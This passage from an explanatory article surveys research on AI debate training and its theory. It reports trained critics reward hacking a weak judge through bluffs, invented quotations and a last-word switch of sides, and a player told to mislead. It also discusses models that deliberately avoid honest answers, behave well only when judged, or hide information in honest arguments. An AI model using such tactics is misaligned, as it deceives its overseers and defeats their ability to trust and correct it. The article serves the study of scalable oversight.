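Some of Bob's critiques worked as intended. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She found a condition that the numbers must meet and answered with the value at the boundary of that condition, about 15.86. Bob pointed out, within his 100-word limit, that no three positive numbers reach that value, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution at that boundary. The judge ruled against Alice. The true minimum is about 15.97.

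Other critiques were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won Bob a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether both players were still improving by pitting Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later versions of Alice did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent progress, and they did not seem to cycle through strategies that each beat the last. Validation accuracy levelled off at about the same time as Alice's progress. A stable win rate between the current players could not have shown that they had stopped improving, because the rate can also stay stable when both improve at the same pace.

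### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see whether it would then gain more from debate. They stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. They compared three games: Alice's solution alone, the solution with Bob's critique, and a longer game in which Alice could answer the critique.

The judge was easiest to fool when it worked alone, harder to fool when it saw a critique, and hardest to fool when it also saw a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

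The debates were not impressive. Bob mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely saying that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Her first solutions still improved, which was the team's aim. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard everything else. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that he may lie, provided that his attacks make Alice's answers better.

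### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the team told Alice to give a convincing but wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower, and early on she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But the judge's votes still set her reward, and solving the problem was an easier way to win. She learned to ignore the instruction in both debate and the baseline, and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. In the baseline, her accuracy then fell again through reward hacking.

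The team also told Bob to make the weakened judge reach the wrong verdict. He invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without instructions to mislead.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt when doing so earns more reward. A model that had learned to mislead in earlier training, or that deliberately behaved well only during training, might respond differently.

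### Changes that did not help

The team also tried simpler ways to protect the judge. Showing it two solutions at once led to faster reward hacking. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy then fell more steeply than in the baseline. In preliminary runs, a frozen model in Bob's role did no better than having no critic, so the team concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice.

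To find out why Bob stopped improving so early, they also froze Alice and trained Bob using the known answers. When they rewarded him for his own verdict on a solution, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob was evidently better at assessing solutions than at persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been hard to change, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from.

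### Why critiques needed a word limit

In all the successful debate runs, the team limited how much Bob could write for the judge. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning had no length limit.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The judge tended to believe longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had an advantage because he read Alice's solution before writing, while she had to prepare for any attack he might make. Even with a 150-word limit, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held.

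Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. But a 150-word limit also restricts honest critiques. A subtle error may take longer to explain, and the judge may then side with Alice even though Bob has found a real mistake. The developer would also have to find the right limit for each kind of task, which is harder without known answers to measure accuracy.

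### A critic who changed sides at the end

The most striking result in Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, was that the critic exploited the judge. The players were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The task was again competition mathematics. In the shorter game, Alice proposed a solution and Bob criticised it. In the longer one, Alice then replied and Bob had the last word.

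Alice's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. It ended up between the accuracy of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the known answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

Bob had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer game he also learned to agree with Alice at first and then call her solution incorrect in his final message, when she could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game, that Bob always gets a higher reward if the judge rejects the solution and that he speaks last. They suggest penalising Bob when Alice can show that a critique is baseless, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They are unsure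 whether these changes would work or whether Bob would learn subtler tricks instead.

Alice could keep improving because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose Bob's attacks lead the judge to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Alice loses most games, but a right solution still gets four times the average reward of a wrong one. Alice can therefore still learn from a judge that rejects most right solutions, as long as it accepts them more often than wrong ones.

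These results come from one run of each kind, with a single random seed. Wells and colleagues also say they put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the game without a critic. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods were no longer distinguishable, because this judge was almost always right at the start and a critic could add little.

### Selecting answers instead of training

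A run of 100 training steps cost Wells and colleagues about $250, and they estimate that training a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the game without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading the exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

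The method imitates training by favouring the moves that score well. To strengthen Alice, it draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of ending up with the one at rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks above k, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. For N = 50 and n = 10, the method selects the top solution 18% of the time and one from the bottom half only 0.1% of the time. To strengthen Bob, the method draws critiques in the same way and keeps the one that lowers Alice's score the most. A developer can strengthen either player separately, which is hard to do in training.

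Arcadia Alignment tested 28 problems in programming, logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. A critique from Bob reversed this. A rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy further on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs. Giving Alice as many extra thinking tokens as the longer debate used did not produce the same gains on programming or logic.

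Choosing Bob's strongest critique, however, made almost no difference compared with taking an ordinary one. The estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. The strongest critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, typically because they contained a concrete case in which Alice's program failed.

One such problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. Alice guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. An ordinary critique checked several small cases and wrongly reported that the formula matched them all, and the judge put the probability that Alice was right at 59%. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6 but the critique gave the true value as 4. The judge's probability then fell to zero.

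The true value is 5, because the walk reaches the first end in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other. The critique had found a real counterexample but made an arithmetic mistake in explaining it. The judge reached the right verdict despite the wrong number, but it had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, so it could not have worked through the calculation.

### Why the results differ

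| Work | How the players improved | Limit on the critic's messages | Effect on answers | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Two speeches | None possible, since the rules assigned them | Accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Training | 50 to 150 words | Peak 2 points above the baseline, then stable | Verdicts stayed reliable much longer |
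| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs | Training | None | Accuracy collapsed | Bob won almost every game |
| Wells and colleagues | Training | 768 tokens | Accuracy rose throughout | Rejected more and more right answers |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among samples | One to three paragraphs | More accurate with a critic on most tasks | Harder to fool with a critic |

The results from Kenton and colleagues are closer to those from Wells and colleagues than the headline findings suggest. In both studies, a critic allowed to write at length learned to win against correct answers. Wells and colleagues' limit of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, several times the length of Kenton and colleagues' longest critiques. Word limits could therefore plausibly explain why only Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable, but that judge was also a stronger model, and no experiment changed only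 the limit across the two setups.

It is less clear why Alice's accuracy collapsed in one case and kept rising in the other. If Bob wins nearly every game, Alice gets almost no reward whether her answer is right or wrong, so she has little to learn from. Wells and colleagues' run was fairly short, so their Bob may not have reached that point.

Kenton and colleagues point to a different weakness in the work of Wells and colleagues. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the rise in accuracy could then come from the model learning to work within that limit. Accuracy rose even in the runs without a critic, which fits this explanation.

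Two groups have tested a fixed critic. It was enough in Arcadia Alignment's experiments but did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment selected among Alice's outputs instead of training her, so the critic may have looked adequate only because she had no chance to learn its weaknesses. Training can gradually teach Alice a trick that she would never have produced at first and can then use on every problem, while selection can only pick from what she already writes, separately for each problem. Arcadia Alignment mentions this limitation and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

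The value of a rebuttal seems to depend on the judge and on who speaks last. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where Alice had the last word, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge. In Wells and colleagues' longer game, the extra messages let Bob change sides at the end. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts, but their players were not trained and so had not learned to exploit rebuttals.

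### Whole exchanges instead of single steps

In cross-examination, Bob sends only the number of a step, so he cannot sway the judge with capital letters, invented quotations or length. In all the training runs that improved Alice's answers, Bob instead wrote free text, and the judge read it together with the whole solution. A longer solution therefore gives the judge more work and more text that can mislead it. A word limit on Bob's text does not shorten Alice's solution. The theorems on cross-examination assume that the judge is right about the disputed step, so they do not cover a judge that believes the longer argument, and the tricks that Bob learned are not evidence against them.

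Kenton and colleagues' judge also had a harder task, because it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct rather than whether each step followed. If Bob shows that step 12 of a solution is wrong, Alice loses under cross-examination. In this experiment, she may still have reached the right answer by luck or by a second mistake that cancels the first, so the judge has to work out the answer itself. It could do that for only about two thirds of the problems. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of the theoretical advantage. Judging the final answer also allows Alice to earn a full reward for a right answer with faulty reasoning.

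Judging single steps would avoid this difficulty, but Alice would have to write her work in small, checkable pieces, which may hurt her performance. Kenton and colleagues suspect that in the failed test with numbered steps, the format drew some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. The test had no Bob, and the judge still read every step, so it doesn't show how cross-examination would have gone.

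People did not judge the games in any of these runs. When Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier work on debate training in 2026, they listed only the runs by Arnesen, Wells and Kenton and their colleagues, all of which used model judges. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to human judgement, since their judge had learned from human verdicts. In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that people could not keep up with training on tasks where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. They expect current models to judge the training of the next ones, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. In the 2023 theory, by contrast, people decide each game.

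Guan and Hou's run came closer to judging single steps because its judges ruled on subclaims. But the judges also labelled the subclaims Bob trained on, so his training required judgements beyond the final one. The players learned too little for this run to show whether a judge that sees only small claims is harder to exploit. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in testing games that encourage players to split a problem into simpler subclaims.

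## Whether training finds the honest strategy

The players in these training runs learned to win, but not always honestly. The theorems about the protocols allow this, because they prove only that an honest strategy exists and secures more than half of the payoff. For a developer to rely on a trained model, training must also find that strategy in a feasible number of games, and the model must still follow it when deployed.

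A proof that a winning strategy exists may not show how to find it, as in the board game Hex. John Nash proved in the 1940s that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy, because an extra stone never does harm. The proof covers boards of every size but gives no winning moves. The debate theorems are more informative because they describe the honest strategy and bound the computation it takes. In cross-examination, for example, Alice runs M and writes down the true transcript. But the model isn't given this description during training, which only makes a behaviour more likely after it has earned a reward.

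### How self-play can circle or stall

Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. Suppose Alice and Bob train in turn, each learning the best reply to the other's current play. Alice plays rock, so Bob learns to play paper. Alice then switches to scissors, Bob to rock, Alice to paper and Bob to scissors, which brings Alice back to rock. Each update improves the result against the current opponent, but neither player gets better overall.

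Smaller updates don't solve the problem by themselves. If Alice plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, Bob gains an average of 0.1 points per game by playing paper, breaks even with rock and loses 0.1 with scissors. Training moves him towards paper, which then moves Alice towards scissors, so the rewards push the players around the equilibrium instead of towards it.

Training can also stall. If Bob already plays each move a third of the time, all of Alice's moves earn the same reward on average, so if she always plays rock, she has no incentive to change. And if both players have stopped trying scissors, they settle on paper and draw every game, even though scissors would beat paper.

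Unlike rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another, debate has an honest strategy that secures more than half of the payoff for the player on the correct side, whatever the opponent does. A player who has found it has little reason to abandon it. Weaker strategies can still beat each other in a cycle. For example, Alice might hide flaws in a contract's definitions until Bob learns to look there, then hide them in the cross-references until he looks there instead. When Kenton and colleagues matched players against earlier and later opponents, they saw no such cycle, but both players stopped improving.

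One reason training can stall is that nearly honest play may earn almost no reward. Suppose that a transcript has 2,000 steps, all of which must be right, and that Bob finds every mistake. If Alice gets each step right with probability 99%, she wins about two games in a billion, so she almost never gets a reward to learn from. At 99.9%, she wins 14% of games. A weaker Bob would let her win more often early in training.

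### Games with too many moves to list

A message of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, gives a debater 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied how players can learn in a game of this size without trying every move. They measure progress by regret, the difference between what the best single message would have earned against the opponent's actual play and what the player did earn. With u for the payoff, x_t for the player's choice in game t and y_t for the opponent's, regret over T games is

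max over messages k of Σ u(k, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t).

If both players of a zero-sum game keep their regret per game small, their average play comes close to an equilibrium, though their play at any given moment may not. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, each player makes every move a third of the time overall but makes a single predictable move at any given moment. Developers normally use the last version of a model. To use the average, they would have to save versions throughout training and pick one at random for each question.

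Chen and colleagues assume that each player has an optimization oracle, a tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This oracle searches for moves and doesn't involve human judgement. Even an exact oracle isn't enough, since an earlier proof they cite shows that an efficient player's regret can still grow with √N, where N is the number of messages. An opponent can also exploit a player who always makes the move that would have done best so far, because that player is predictable.

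Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader fixes this by adding a random bonus to each message's past reward and playing the message with the highest total. Over T games with N possible messages, regret then grows no faster than √(T ln N). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, ln N is about 693. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on regret per game falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 games and to 0.01 after about 6.9 million.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to a second kind of regret, the gain a player could have made by replacing one message with another every time it was played. This second kind matters in games where the players' interests are not fully opposed. With 69,000 games and 99% reliability, the extended method would use the search tool more than a million times per game. Debate is zero-sum, so the simpler method is enough, and it uses the tool only once per game.

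In one special case, the existence of a winning strategy is enough to ensure that training learns it. Suppose a few messages earn the full reward against every opponent, while all others earn at most ε. As the games continue, the share of play that goes to the other messages falls towards ε. Debate does not fit this case well, because a flawed answer can earn a high reward while Bob is too weak to find the flaw.

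These results also depend mostly on the search tool. The best reply to an obfuscated argument is to point out the flaw, which by definition nobody can feasibly find. Even for ordinary arguments, finding a good reply among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages is the skill that training is supposed to teach. The theorem for prover-estimator debate has a similar gap, since it describes players already close to their best strategies.

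In a small experiment that accompanied the theory, GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about long texts that the judge could not see. The researchers added noise to the judge's feedback, to the debaters' choice of words, or to both. The judge was right most often with both kinds of noise, and the gain over debates without noise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared three variants. They also didn't train the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise helps players learn.

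### Learning what the judge accepts

Chen and colleagues treat the payoffs as fixed and give the search tool access to them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that real players don't know at the start how the verifier will rule. If they did, they could work out all the right answers without training. Earlier theory shows that debate can certify an answer, but not that players can learn to give it. Lechner and colleagues consider learning the more important problem, because they expect an AI system's advantage over people to come more from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power.

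In their model, a verifier v reads a question x, an argument p from Alice and a reply r from Bob, and outputs 0 or 1 as the answer. Let h be the rule that gives the right answer to every question. The verifier validates h if, for every x, exactly one answer y meets the condition

there is a p such that v(x, p, r) = y for every r,

and that y is h(x). In other words, Alice has an argument for the right answer that no reply can overturn, and no such argument for the wrong one. In longer debates, arguments and replies alternate in the same way.

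The players know only that the verifier belongs to some class 𝒱. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, the players argue over it, and they learn the verdict. A mistake is a proposed answer that differs from h(x). The players never find out directly whether an answer was a mistake, because a poorly argued debate can end in a wrong verdict.

In one of the paper's examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Alice can use either of two arguments. Only one is conclusive, and she doesn't know which. Bob replies "yes" or "no".

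| Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob says no | Verdict if Bob says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | the right answer | the right answer |
| Inconclusive | no | yes |

Two cooperating players can solve this with at most one mistake. Bob says "no" in both of the first two rounds while Alice tries each argument once. Only the conclusive argument can then produce a verdict of "yes", so the right answer is "yes" if either round ends in that verdict and "no" otherwise. Alice proposes "no" in the first round and, unless the verdict has already determined the answer, "yes" in the second, so she is wrong exactly once.

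Lechner and colleagues define a quantity, the debate learning dimension, that gives the corresponding number for any class of verifiers. They imagine an environment that chooses questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, but whose verdicts must always fit at least one verifier in the class. A debate tree 𝒯 lists its response to everything the team might do, and a path q through the tree is one possible run. If m(h, q) counts the rounds in which Alice's answer differs from h, the dimension is

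sup over 𝒯 of min over q of max over h of m(h, q),

where h ranges over the rules that still fit the verdicts on the path. Their main theorem states that a team with a deterministic strategy can guarantee a finite number of mistakes exactly when this dimension is finite, and that the best possible guarantee equals the dimension. In the example it is 1. The theorem gives no estimate of the dimension for people judging contracts or research, so it doesn't tell a developer how long training would take.

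### Opponents or partners

In the same example, opposing players can also succeed, depending on how Bob plays. Suppose Alice picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps both as long as she wins, and switches to a combination she hasn't tried when she loses. If Bob always contradicts her, she loses with every combination except the right answer and the conclusive argument, which she finds after 1.5 losses on average. If Bob always agrees with her, the wrong answer with the inconclusive argument wins every time, so she never changes it in the quarter of runs that start with it.

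Lechner and colleagues point out that both versions of Bob are optimal if the aim is to minimise his losses in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice has the right answer and the conclusive argument from the start, and Bob loses every game whatever he says. They therefore propose judging him by regret, which ignores the games he could not have won. Let U be the number of those games, and let L_A and L_B be the numbers of games that Alice and Bob lose. Alice's answer is right in all U games, and every game has one loser, so

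mistakes ≤ T − U = L_A + (L_B − U).

If Alice knew the verifier, she could win every game, so L_A is her regret. Bob's regret is L_B − U. If both regrets stay small, Alice makes few mistakes. The example is mainly a warning about the worst-case standard. In actual debate training, Bob receives his reward after every game and gets nothing for agreeing, so he has a reason to contradict Alice as long as he sometimes tries it.

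Small regret is not always possible, though. In another example, the players know that the right answer is "no" to every question except one. But for each new question, only one of two arguments is conclusive, and earlier questions give no hint which, so an opposing Bob can beat Alice half the time, however long they train. Lechner and colleagues prove that players who minimise worst-case regret in this example can answer half of the questions wrongly, while a team makes at most one mistake. An Alice who always answered "no" to the ordinary questions and guessed which argument was conclusive would do as well as the team, but she has the same worst-case regret as an Alice who is often wrong.

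They conclude that developers should explore training with cooperating models. But their team is built with the goal of making few mistakes. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward models for making few mistakes, and rewarding both players when Alice wins would give them an incentive to mislead the judge together. Cooperation is safe if both models already have the goal of giving the right answer, which debate training is supposed to instill.

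### A few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes

Lechner and colleagues also study what happens when up to k verdicts are wrong. In their example, the right answer is the same for every question, but the players don't know what it is. Each question has four combinations of an argument and a reply. One combination leads to the wrong verdict, and the players can't tell which. Without judging errors, three quarters of verdicts are right on average, so the players soon work out the answer. They can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine, however many questions follow.

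Now suppose that judging errors produce the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the players argue. The verdict is then right with probability 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2, so it gives the players no more information than a coin toss. Over 300 questions, about 100 badly judged rounds lead to about 150 wrong answers.

More generally, for every dimension d there are classes in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised team strategy can limit the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd for any class of dimension d. When a learner sees an answer label after every question, as in standard online learning, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate approaches that of the labels. In debate, the players' error rate may never approach the judge's. With d = 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the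 time could leave the players wrong on 10% of questions, up to a constant factor.

These lower bounds assume that the errors are badly placed and the class of verifiers is unfavourable. Random mistakes by a human judge would often do less damage, but reward hacking increases the damage because it leads the players towards the questions the judge gets wrong.

### Staying honest in use

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, debate training makes honesty the best-rewarded behaviour if developers can also guarantee enough exploration, solve the problem of obfuscated arguments and obtain good human input. Continued training then has to keep the model honest in use, in a setting that can tolerate rare errors. The evidence for these premises is uneven:

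| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The players become good at the game | Some: they improved in training runs, but with model judges and mostly on mathematics |
| Training explores enough to find honest play | Little, and no guarantee |
| Alice can't win with an obfuscated argument | Partial theory: prover-estimator debate removes almost all of the reward, but also leaves honest arguments very little |
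| People answer the judge's questions well enough | Mixed results from experiments, and no training run with human judges |
| Continued training keeps the model honest | None from debate, since no training run followed a model into use |
| The setting tolerates rare errors | Depends on the use, and a developer can partly assess it in advance |

The lack of obfuscated arguments in recent experiments is only weak evidence against the problem. In a comment on the theory, Irving writes that later oversight experiments, with or without debate, lacked the statistical power to detect it. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets that test for it directly.

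Exploration is a separate assumption because training can reward only what the model tries. If Alice gives an honest answer to a certain kind of question once in a million attempts, 100,000 games will probably contain no example to reward. A model could also avoid honest answers on purpose so that training does not strengthen them. In a mild test of this, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and she still gave enough right ones for training to reward.

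Continued training can correct a model only after it has made a mistake. A theorem that limits the total number of mistakes, like the one from Lechner and colleagues, doesn't limit when they happen, so a model could make all of them after months of good behaviour. If an AI research assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day, one in 1,000 is dishonest, and retraining takes a week to correct a new kind of dishonesty, about seven dishonest decisions get through. A company can accept this if each one wastes at most a day of computing, but not if a single one could copy the model to an outside server. Correction also works only if the model can't tell which decisions people will judge, because otherwise it could be honest only in those.

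### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

A model could also win every debate honestly and still pursue an aim its developer never intended. Many sets of true statements can support the same right answer. In the caffeine review, Alice could choose accurate studies that establish the right conclusion and leave the reader with a good impression of one coffee producer.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe such a player by the sum

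U = Φ + λΨ.

Here Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the player gives to Ψ. The player chooses the strategy with the highest expected U among those whose expected Φ stays above an acceptable level. The more ways there are to win, the more freedom the player has to pursue Ψ.

Holland and colleagues apply this to the 2023 protocol for human answers that vary, which has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice states. Within that tolerance, she can choose among slightly different numbers and still win. They show that these choices can convey information unrelated to the question. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the final verdict is correct.

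A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge small deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves Alice less freedom but gives the verifier more work, and it covers only the kind of disclosure studied. The result describes what a player with a hidden aim could do and is no evidence that trained models have such aims. If a model did have one, the debate reward would not discourage it, because every way of winning earns the same reward. Showing the human judge only one disputed step would limit what the judge learns from Alice's other choices, but it would not protect the people who later read her whole answer.

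### Whether a weak judge can train a much stronger model

Scalable oversight is the supervision of models more capable than their supervisors. Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI risk, debated its prospects at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects that current human institutions, or any much like them, could not align a superintelligent system. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

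Irving disagrees, though not because he is confident in current methods. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale and that obfuscated arguments have no good solution. He also said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad moves that happen to beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. He expects the same problem with any reward function of fixed strength if training continues long enough.

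AlphaGo Zero avoided this because its opponent improved as fast as it did and the rules scored every game correctly. In debate, Bob can improve along with Alice but the human judge does not, so the protocols make the judge's question easier. The case for a weak judge therefore depends on Bob being able to reduce a dispute to a question people answer reliably, and on Alice being unable to steer it towards one they get wrong.

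Irving thinks that as models pass human ability, a model already close to good behaviour might help supervise its own training and move closer still. He thinks small errors in the reward could instead grow as the model learns to exploit them. He doubts that experiments on current models can settle which will happen. People can argue for hours over dozens or hundreds of points, but he told 80,000 Hours that when models argue as opponents, their accuracy breaks down after a few turns. His new research organisation, Resolution, plans to study the known obstacles through proofs and through small experiments designed to reproduce them.
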